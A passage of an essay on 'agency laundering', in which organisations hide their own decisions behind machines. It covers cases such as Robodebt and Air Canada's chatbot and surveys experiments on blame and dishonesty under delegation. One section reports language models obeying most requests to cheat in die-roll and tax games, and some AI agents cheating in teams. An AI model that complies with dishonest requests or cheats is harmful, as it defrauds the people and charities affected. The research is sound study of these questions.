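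Danaher does not say who should ask his questions or who should judge the answers. If the director may do both, the questions provide no safeguard. An outside examiner could do better, but would need the hospital's records, enough time to study them, and some account of how the machine weighs one patient against another. Neither the examiner nor the public would get that account from the opaque systems that Danaher sometimes prefers.

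## How people use machines to disown decisions

The hospital director who blames a machine for closing a ward is invented, but organisations have made similar excuses for real decisions. This is called "agency laundering", by analogy with money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legal business so that it all looks honest. Someone who launders agency mixes their own decision with the work of a committee, a bureaucracy or a machine so that others cannot see whose decision it was.

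### Five conditions

The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham develop the definition in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), using the example of an imaginary university department. The chair controls the curriculum and wants to abolish phlogiston studies, but doing so herself would infuriate the phlogiston specialists. She therefore gives the decision to a committee that she knows wants the subject gone. When the specialists complain, she answers that the committee decided.

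An agent, *a*, launders its agency when all of the following are true:

1. *a* is morally responsible for some area of decisions, X.
2. *a* ensures that something else, *b*, is part of the cause of what happens in X. This may be a person, a process or a machine.
3. *a* attributes morally relevant qualities to what *b* does, such as neutrality or reliability, whether openly or by implication.
4. Through 2 and 3, *a* obscures how far *a* caused what happened in X.
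5. Because of 4, *a* does not adequately account for events in X for which *a* is morally responsible.

Rubel and colleagues divide moral responsibility into three parts, which they illustrate with H. L. A. Hart's story of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The captain had a duty to keep the ship safe, her drinking helps to explain the wreck, and she had the capacity and information that responsibility requires. Someone responsible in this way owes other people an explanation of her reasons. The department chair avoids giving one, which Rubel and colleagues think is wrong even if abolishing the subject was a good idea.

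Condition 5 separates laundering from ordinary delegation. In another version of the story, the chair again knows how the committee will vote, because nearly everyone in the department wants to abolish the subject. But she appoints the committee because she believes in democratic government. She then owes her colleagues an explanation only for appointing it, and she can give that explanation honestly. Outsiders might see the same appointment and vote in both versions, so they would need evidence of the chair's reasons, such as her emails, to tell the two apart.

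### Facebook's advertising categories

In 2017, journalists at ProPublica used Facebook's automated system to buy an advertisement aimed at a category of users called "Jew hater". The category had more than 2,200 members. The system rated this too small for an effective campaign and suggested adding other categories, including "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. After ProPublica published the story, Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles, and promised to deal with the problem. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote that the company had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

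Rubel and colleagues think all five conditions hold. Facebook runs the platform and already restricts some kinds of advertising, so it is responsible for whether racists can easily find an audience there. It lets an algorithm generate and suggest the categories. It sells advertisements on that basis without human checks, which implies that the categories are relevant and the results acceptable. Its explanation then draws attention to the algorithm and away from the company's decision to save the cost of human reviewers, a decision Facebook never accounts for.

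They accept that Sandberg's statement was probably true and do not claim that anyone at Facebook wanted to help anti-Semites. The company may have been negligent, or it may have met its other duties. Either way, it owed people an explanation of why it had built a system that ran with so little supervision, and saying that it meant no harm does not explain that.

Condition 3 excludes very little, because almost anyone who uses a tool for an important purpose implies that it works. So the verdict depends on conditions 4 and 5, and on how much explanation is enough. A defender of Facebook could say that the company explained where the categories came from and promised to change them, which is a reasonable start. But the explanation left out the part that benefited Facebook, which was the saving on labour.

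Uber's app reminds drivers how close they are to an earnings target. Rubel and colleagues do not count this as laundering, because Uber has said openly that the reminders are meant to encourage driving. The app also tells drivers when and where higher "surge" fares are likely. If enough drivers respond, the shortage of drivers ends and the higher fares disappear, sometimes before a driver has picked anyone up. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, said of surge fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber designed the surge system and used its own forecasts to attract the drivers, so Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering.

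### Gaps, mistakes and misplaced blame

Agency laundering differs from a responsibility gap in that somebody is responsible and hides it. The two are easy to confuse because people can launder their agency by claiming that there is a gap. Matthias imagined a toy robot that injures a child while learning its way around a house. Rubel and colleagues add to the example that the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. Perhaps nobody could have predicted this particular collision, but the manufacturer still chose to sell the toy without that testing. If it says that the learning process was opaque and the injury unforeseeable, it launders its agency. A manufacturer that had tested the toy thoroughly could say the same thing truthfully.

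An official who trusts a faulty system, and says so when it fails, has made an honest mistake. The official may have been careless but has not obscured anything. An official who sincerely believes that the computer is to blame is harder to classify. Rubel and colleagues think their definition allows for accidental laundering, and they leave open how much it matters morally. Accidental laundering matters less to the slippery-slope objection, which is mainly about devious actors who look for excuses and would take advantage of a new one. The confused official needs a better understanding of the system.

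Responsibility can also become obscure without anyone trying to hide it, because so many people contributed, which Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts her example of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error that implied it had not, and the technician gave another. So many programmers and executives had helped to develop the machine that it was hard to identify the key individuals. An organisation may also divide up a decision deliberately to produce this confusion, which would be laundering.

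Elish herself writes about blame that falls on the wrong human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", an operator who had only limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident. Yet within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error.

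In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish points out that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have only been watching, so it is unclear whether anyone could have done this job well.

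An organisation can therefore blame the machine to protect its staff, or a junior employee to protect the machine. This complicates attempts to prevent laundering by requiring a human to approve every automated decision. Under such a rule, the hospital could no longer say that the computer had decided, but it could blame a doctor who had thirty seconds to check each case.

### Passing off an ordinary decision as a tragic one

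If society accepted Danaher's argument, people who use machines to disown decisions would have another excuse. The hospital director could say that foresight would not have helped because every option would have wronged somebody, whereas Facebook could say only that it had not foreseen what its system would do.

Calling the decision tragic discourages questions more effectively than calling the machine neutral. Staff who believe only that the machine was neutral can still ask why the director used it and whether a person would have decided better. If they also believe the choice was tragic, they will not expect a better answer, and they may think it cruel to press the director for one.

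The director can base the conflict partly on fact. Almost any commercial decision affects several groups, so a manager can describe a conflict between safety and profit as one between safety and affordable prices. An official can also appeal to a real conflict that the law has already settled, such as the one between taxpayers and welfare claimants over who should qualify for a payment.

Danaher's first reply to the charge of laundering is that a truly tragic choice leaves nothing of value to launder. This reply fails if the tragedy is a pretext. A director who closes a ward for financial reasons ought to take responsibility, and staff and patients lose something valuable if the director avoids it.

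The reply also has trouble with some choices that really are tragic. Danaher mainly asks whether anyone should bear the burden of the choice, but Rubel and colleagues are concerned with the explanation that the launderer avoids giving. Their department chair may have been right to abolish the subject and still wronged her colleagues by hiding her reasons. Suppose a hospital with too few ventilators compares several allocation systems and buys the one that most often favours patients with private insurance. When relatives complain, the hospital says the machine decided. The shortage was real, and nobody deserves blame for failing to save every patient, but the hospital has concealed a choice it ought to explain.

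Danaher could answer that delegating a choice is a separate act from resolving it. He compares the delegator to people who take a moral conflict to an arbitrator. Their decision to go to arbitration is "sealed off" from the way the arbitrator resolves the conflict, and this separation is the point of arbitration. This answer is convincing as long as they do not know what the arbitrator will decide. But a hospital that has tried out a system on last year's patients knows roughly which groups the system will favour, even if the hospital cannot predict the result for any one patient. It is then in much the same position as the chair who picked her committee.

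### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. Its promoters said automation would save billions of dollars (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*).

The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which treats a person's income as if it had arrived evenly over the year. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 total over all 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, and so seems to owe the government money.

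Robodebt was neither a tragic choice nor a responsibility gap. The law already set out how to calculate income, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging did not comply with it. The calculation also did not involve a learning machine whose behaviour nobody could foresee. Justice Murphy, who approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, said it should have been "obvious" to the government that many welfare recipients do not have a stable income. The scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019.

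Opinions about the officials' honesty have changed as more evidence has emerged. The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021) reported that Justice Murphy was not convinced the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He said one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The Royal Commission later referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses and announced its findings in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. The anti-corruption commission referred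 neither for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice he received was misleading. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that this clears him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a new settlement for the victims, under which the government will pay another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Group members had received about A$112 million in 2022.

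Robodebt fits the definition of agency laundering only in part. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission regarded the removal of human involvement as a key factor in the harm. But the corruption findings are about people who deceived other people, and neither official was found to have used the computer as an excuse. Condition 4 requires the machine to help hide the responsibility, and the evidence for that is weaker. Wilson's conduct is perhaps more worrying for anyone who hopes that outside scrutiny will prevent abuse, because the Ombudsman was an outside examiner and an official still misled the investigation.

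### Dismissals, sentences and a refund

The Houston school district provides a clearer example of laundering. In 2012 it set out to dismiss its least effective teachers, using SAS software that estimated each teacher's contribution to pupils' test results. Over the first three years, the district got rid of 20 to 25 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores, because SAS kept the method secret. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes, explaining that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score too.

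The district defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. In 2014 the American Statistical Association noted that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on these test scores, and that rankings based on the scores are unstable. The district therefore had poor evidence when it told dismissed teachers they were ineffective, and Rubel and colleagues conclude that it laundered its responsibility for dismissing them. The district might have tried to call these choices tragic, since a dismissal can set a teacher's livelihood against pupils' education, but it claimed to be measuring performance.

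The teachers sued the district for violating their right to due process. In 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss this claim before trial, and the parties settled later that year. Rubel and colleagues report that the court agreed with the teachers, but it never issued a final judgment on the claim.

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, the risk-scoring system that ProPublica had criticised, classed him as high risk, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him in the maximum range. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no error, because the judge had also given independent reasons, including Loomis's earlier conduct under supervision. The court also prohibited judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues see this as a way to avoid laundering, since the judge has to account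 for the sentence. If the judge had merely written that he agreed with COMPAS, they would have called it laundering.

The judge may have made up his reasons after seeing the COMPAS score. The Wisconsin rule does not prevent this, because a judge who relies entirely on COMPAS can still write a paragraph about the defendant's record. But under the rule the judge cannot blame the software, and a higher court can examine the reasons he gives.

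In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued almost openly that its machine was responsible. Its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada then refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow such claims, and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal in British Columbia understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$800. The decision about the refund was not a tragic one, and the airline did not claim that it was.

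### Air France Flight 447

Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots of an Airbus of this type give instructions to a computer, which controls the aircraft. French investigators found that ice had affected the speed sensors, and that the crew mishandled the problem and put the plane into a stall.

Elish uses the crash as an example of a moral crumple zone. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Pilots who rarely fly by hand lose the skills they need to take over, but this does not count as a fault in the autopilot. So when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

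A French court has since come closer to Elish's view. Airbus and Air France blamed pilot error, and a lower court acquitted both companies in 2023. In May 2026 an appeals court convicted them of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* reports. Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor problems. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, a few minutes' revenue for either. Both said they would appeal to France's highest court, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

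The ruling makes it harder to blame the pilots, but it does not show that the companies were trying to disown their responsibility. They may have sincerely believed that the crew caused the crash, and the investigators' report gave them some reason to believe it.

### Whether abuse needs an accepted gap

The organisations in these cases did not need society to accept a responsibility gap before they tried to avoid answering for what they had done. No law excused Houston's dismissals or Air Canada's advice on the ground that a machine had produced them. This supports Danaher to some extent, because much of the harm that the slippery-slope objection predicts already happens without such acceptance.

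The objector can reply that the excuses failed because the law did not permit responsibility gaps. The tribunal could reject Air Canada's argument quickly because it had no legal reason to consider whether nobody might be responsible for a chatbot's mistake. If the law recognised gaps for tragic choices, the Houston district could have argued that each dismissal was a tragic choice. A court would then have had to hear evidence about the competing claims of teachers and pupils before considering whether the scores were any good. Even without such arguments, the Robodebt victims waited until 2026 for full compensation, and the families of the passengers on Flight 447 waited 17 years for a conviction.

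None of these organisations defended itself by claiming that its choice was tragic, perhaps because tragedy is not currently a recognised excuse and blaming a computer or a pilot is easier. If responsibility gaps were accepted, organisations would have a reason to start making this claim, but these cases cannot show how often they would do so or how often they would succeed. The cases are also unrepresentative. They came to light because journalists, teachers, welfare recipients or bereaved families kept asking questions, and an organisation that successfully uses a machine to disown a decision may never face an inquiry. Unlike court records, experiments can compare what people do when they can delegate with what they do when they cannot.

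## Experiments on blame and dishonesty when people delegate

The slippery-slope objection assumes that people who delegate to a machine receive less blame, and that some of them will exploit this. Either claim could be true without the other. Observers might blame people less when they use a machine even if hardly anyone delegates for that reason, or people might cheat more through a machine even if observers blame them just as much. Researchers have mostly tested the two claims in separate experiments.

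### Delegating to another person

Experiments without machines provide a baseline. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair division, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for A and B and 1 point each for the other two. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group. When A chose the unfair division directly, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost an average of 1.31 points and B lost 3.96.

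Players exploited this by delegating more often when punishment was possible (56 per cent) than when it was not (17 per cent). Players who delegated also earned the most, with an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for those who chose fairly and 4.73 for those who chose unfairly. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

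Yet the victims were no worse off overall. With punishment possible, 38 per cent of groups ended up with the unfair division when A had to choose alone, and 39 per cent did when A could delegate. Delegation did change who took the blame. About 60 per cent of the Bs who received the decision chose fairly, even though the unfair division would have given them more before any punishment.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, found much more harm. In their three experiments, people repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The results probably differed because these people could choose their agents and tended to choose the ones who gave least. A hospital buying an allocation system has a similar choice.

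People can shift blame even to a delegate with no real power. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports that people who acted selfishly through an intermediary were punished less and earned more than those who did so directly, although the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The intermediary was also punished more than when the other person chose directly, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

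Bartling and Fischbacher also let A delegate to a die, which picked the unfair division with probability 0.4. When it did, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A chose that division directly. So delegating to a device that nobody can punish protected A somewhat, though less than delegating to a human did.

To explain the pattern, they propose that people are responsible for an unfair result to the extent that their choices made it more likely. Suppose observers expect 30 per cent of groups to end up with the unfair division, and expect B to choose it 40 per cent of the time. By delegating, A raises the probability from 30 to 40 per cent, and B's unfair choice then raises it to 100. A therefore bears 10/70, or one seventh, of the responsibility, and B bears the rest. This measure predicted punishment better than theories based on dislike of inequality or on repaying unkindness. By the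 same reasoning, a hospital bears nearly all the responsibility if it picks a system it knows will favour insured patients, because that choice alone makes the result almost certain. But observers will judge it that way only if they find out what the hospital knew.

### Whether a machine lowers blame

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, compared human and machine delegates. They gave 149 participants at a German university five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The researchers drew one of the ten chosen answers at random, and the other participant received extra money only if it was correct. The delegate was a fellow participant for 76 people and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers programmed the algorithm to perform as well as the people in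 the same session.

That participant could add up to 40 units (€4) to the chooser's pay or subtract up to 40. Participants stated their amounts in advance for every combination of delegating or not and success or failure. The average adjustments were:

| Delegate available | Outcome | Chooser used own work | Chooser delegated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Success | +20.28 | +20.94 | 0.720 |
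| Machine | Success | +23.78 | +27.00 | 0.106 |
| Human | Failure | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.559 |
| Machine | Failure | +8.53 | +12.96 | 0.041 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. People whose machine failed did better than people who failed on their own, while people whose human delegate failed gained nothing by delegating. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment. But the "punishment" was on average a smaller reward, and the advantage was 4.43 units, or about 44 cents.

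Feier and colleagues found a significant result for machines and an insignificant one for humans, but this does not establish that the two differ, and they report no direct test of the difference. Their averages and p-values allow a rough test. When the outcome was a failure, the benefit of having delegated was 3.46 units larger with a machine than with a human, with a standard error of about 2.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.2. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a machine provides a better excuse than a person does.

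A larger experiment found no such advantage. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) asked 633 Americans to judge people who had chosen between 100 points for themselves and a split of 60 for themselves and 40 for a carbon-offset charity. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker. They spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice, 4.35 when another person had advised it, and 4.33 when the language model GPT-4 had. Advice to be selfish therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a person or from AI. The judges rated selfish decision-makers as more responsible when the advice came from AI than when it came from a person, but did not punish them more. Advice leaves the final decision with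 a human, so this is only indirect evidence about delegation.

Some studies even suggest that people blame a human more when that human works with a machine. In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had about 1,800 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants, without revealing which member was at fault. Participants gave a human team member more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, by between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that an AI has less freedom to act. They did not preregister the studies, and the bank employee worked alongside the AI rather than delegating a decision to it. But *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*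 similarly reports that people in the United States, Japan and Germany were all willing to hold humans responsible for harm that AI systems did under their supervision.

The results for drivers are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both it and the human made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. It also cites a finding that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expect developers to pay more. This fits the distinction between culpability gaps and compensation gaps, since people assign blame differently from the duty to pay.

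Danaher's proposal relieves doctors only if observers stop blaming them. Evidence that machines reduce blame would therefore support both his hope for relief and his critics' prediction of abuse.

### Blaming the machine for one's own wrongs

People may accept the excuse more readily when it is their own. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants in total. In one, participants imagined that they, or a stranger called Riley, had kept $8 out of $10 and given a partner $2 after consulting Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts. They rated the decision-maker from −50 to 50, with lower numbers for worse conduct and more blame. When Delphi's verdict on the split was favorable, they rated themselves at −11.6 and Riley at −20.8. When it was unfavorable, they rated themselves more harshly (−18.2) than Riley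 (−12.9).

In another of the studies, participants imagined that they or a stranger had chosen an "Assertive" driving mode for a Tesla, which then hit a pedestrian. They judged themselves slightly less harshly than the stranger (−32.6 versus −36.0). They also rated the car as having more of a mind of its own when it was theirs (3.9 versus 3.5 on a seven-point scale).

Dong and Bocian point out that participants only imagined these wrongs, and that future studies could compare AI with human partners. Nyilasy and colleagues' data allow such a comparison. People gave themselves less responsibility than they gave someone else in the same position, by 8.5 points when the teammate was an AI and 9.8 points when the teammate was human. So they favoured themselves about as much with an AI teammate as with a human one.

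The way a company presents a machine may matter more. In the three studies of *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that people who see a human-like mind in an AI blame it more for moral wrongs, and warns that others could use AI as a scapegoat. Feier and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm no name, voice or face. A hospital that gave its allocation system a name and a friendly manner might shift more blame onto it than their experiment suggests.

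### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied what people ask machines to do. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who always reported a six earned 60.

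In the first study, with 597 people, some participants reported the rolls themselves and others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. Participants instructed the program by writing a rule stating what to report for each number, choosing one of three sets of example data to train it, or setting a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In the second study, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and the results were very similar. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated, about 75 per cent were honest when they wrote rules, 50 per cent when they chose training data, and 15 per cent when they set the dial.

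Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has plainly asked for a lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine, so the person need not think of it as lying.

The figure for the dial probably overstates the effect. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the observed figure. A person who moved it one notch from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the scoring does not explain the whole difference.

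Much of the increase seems to come from vague instructions rather than from machines as such. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a chatbot. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no significant difference between the two kinds of agent. The fourth study used a tax game in which 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, with 35 per cent of declared income going to the Red Cross. They intended the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human agent 85.0 per cent. That difference is small but statistically significant, and Köbis and colleagues note that it could add up to a lot across a whole tax system.

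A hospital director who tells a system to "improve efficiency" is like someone turning the dial. If the director had to write down which patients the system should turn away, they would find it harder to avoid noticing what the instruction means.

### Delegates that do not refuse

Humans and machines differed far more in how they responded to dishonest requests. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 human agents in the die task and 869 in the tax game. The human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The machines carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax game. In one set of die-task tests, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent.

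In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the victims did no worse under delegation because many delegates chose fairly. Delegating to a machine that follows orders removes this protection, so dishonest outcomes could become more common even if people's requests to machines are no worse than their requests to other people.

Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse, using three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a task-specific reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the user's request worked best. In the die task, only that ban stopped the three models other than GPT-4 from mostly cheating. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the messages. In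 the tax game, the milder messages also worked fairly well at the end of the request, except with Llama, but the task-specific reminder had no significant effect in the system prompt.

The most effective safeguard, a ban written for each specific task, is also the most awkward to use. A dishonest user will not add it voluntarily, so an operator would have to attach it to every request automatically and foresee what users might ask for.

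These models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) measured cheating by AI agents working in teams. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while those running on GPT-5.6 Sol always did. Agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45 per cent of the time when another agent on the team behaved honestly and 98 per cent of the time when that agent cheated. The experiment did not test whether agents obey dishonest requests, but such large differences give a dishonest person a reason to look for a model that will cheat. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

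### Whether people look for the excuse

There is less evidence that people delegate to machines to escape blame. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, 56 per cent of participants delegated when the delegate was a machine and 46 per cent when it was human, not a significant difference. The people who delegated mostly thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which gave them an honest reason to delegate. But the experiment was too small to settle the question, because it had about 75 people in each group and would have needed nearly 400 to detect a difference of ten percentage points reliably.

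About half of participants delegated whichever method was on offer, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. After trying the tasks themselves and through agents, 74 per cent of participants in both the die and tax studies said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it. Köbis and colleagues suggest having people do the task themselves by default.

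Delegating to machines does not always make people more selfish. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that participants in economic games often delegated to a language model when they could do so secretly, but this did not lower payoffs. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation when people delegated in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

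People may not have learned yet that a machine can provide an excuse. Bartling and Fischbacher's players delegated more as they gained experience, and Feier and colleagues warn that once the leniency they observed becomes widely known, others may exploit it. Managers with lawyers and press officers would presumably learn this faster than students playing a game once.

### A direct test of the objection

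None of these experiments tests the slippery-slope objection. The stakes were a few cents or euros, whereas the hospital director could lose a career. Most of the choices were between selfishness and fairness or honesty, or depended on who was better at puzzles, so they were not tragic. The leniency of Feier and colleagues' participants may not carry over to a case in which every option wrongs somebody. Most importantly, the objection concerns what will happen if society adopts a rule that excuses people for what their machines do, and none of the experiments varied whether such a rule was in place. They show only how people behave under existing attitudes.

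A direct test could use real donations. Some participants would act as managers, each with enough money to pay for one of two patients' treatments. In half the cases, the patients would have equally strong claims, and the manager would earn the same either way. In the rest, one patient would have a much stronger claim, but the manager would earn a bonus if the money went to the other. Managers could choose the patient themselves or set a machine's priorities and let it choose. Other participants, acting as the public, would see only the outcome and the manager's account of it, and could pay to reduce the manager's earnings.

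The experimenters would randomly assign each manager to one of three rules:

- **Ban:** Managers may use the machine, but the public can penalise them for its choices as if they had made those choices themselves.
- **Free permission:** Managers who delegate and declare that the choice was tragic are immune from penalties.
- **Audited permission:** The same declaration gives immunity, but an auditor who knows the facts checks some declarations. Managers who lied lose their immunity and their bonus.

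The experimenters would count how often managers with a bonus at stake falsely declared a tragic choice, and how often the patient with the stronger claim lost out. They would also measure how much the public penalised managers who had faced equal claims, since this is the unfair blame that Danaher wants to remove. The public would also rate how blameworthy each manager was, because a rule can abolish a penalty without changing what people think.

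If the objection is right, more patients with the stronger claim would lose out under free permission than under the ban, and this harm would outweigh the relief to honest managers. Audits would also fail to solve the problem at a reasonable cost. If audits kept false declarations rare while honest managers still escaped unfair penalties, the claim that no affordable safeguard works would look much weaker. Detecting a rise in false declarations from 25 to 35 per cent would take about 330 managers with a bonus at stake under each rule.

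Two additions would help identify why managers delegate. Some groups could play without penalties, as in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, to show how much delegation comes from fear of punishment. Managers could also bid for the right to delegate. Feess (2024), in *Estimating peoples' dilution of responsibility through delegation*, registered an experiment of this sort, which measures how much people will pay to make a selfish division more likely, either by deciding themselves or through a randomly chosen agent. If managers bid more under free permission when a bonus was at stake, they would probably be paying for the excuse that delegation gives them.

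So far the design tests only whether people abuse a fixed permission. To test whether the permission grows, the experimenters could let participants vote, after several rounds, on extending immunity to cases in which one patient's claim is slightly stronger. If participants who had been given the permission voted for the extension more often than those who had been under the ban, that would be evidence of a slope in the strict sense. An hour-long laboratory experiment could detect such a change in attitudes, but it could not reproduce the falling costs that probably matter more.

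## Ban, free permission or permission with conditions

Governments have to choose among these three policies without waiting for such an experiment, and each leads to different mistakes. A ban on responsibility gaps stops the hospital director from blaming a machine for closing the ward, but it also stops exhausted doctors from handing over the ventilator decisions. Free permission helps both the doctors and the director. Permission with conditions requires somebody to screen each proposal to delegate, which costs money and will turn away some such doctors and let through some such directors.

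### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose organisations propose 100 delegations in a year. Sixty are warranted and would each bring a net benefit of 10. The other 40 are unwarranted and would each do a net harm of 20.

A ban scores 0, because nothing goes ahead. Free permission scores 60 × 10 − 40 × 20 = −200. Now let a regulator screen every proposal at a cost of 1 each, passing 80 per cent of the warranted ones and stopping 75 per cent of the unwarranted ones. Then 48 warranted and 10 unwarranted delegations go ahead, and the score is

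48 × 10 − 10 × 20 − 100 × 1 = +180.

Conditions do best here, even though the regulator wrongly refuses 12 good proposals and wrongly approves 10 bad ones.

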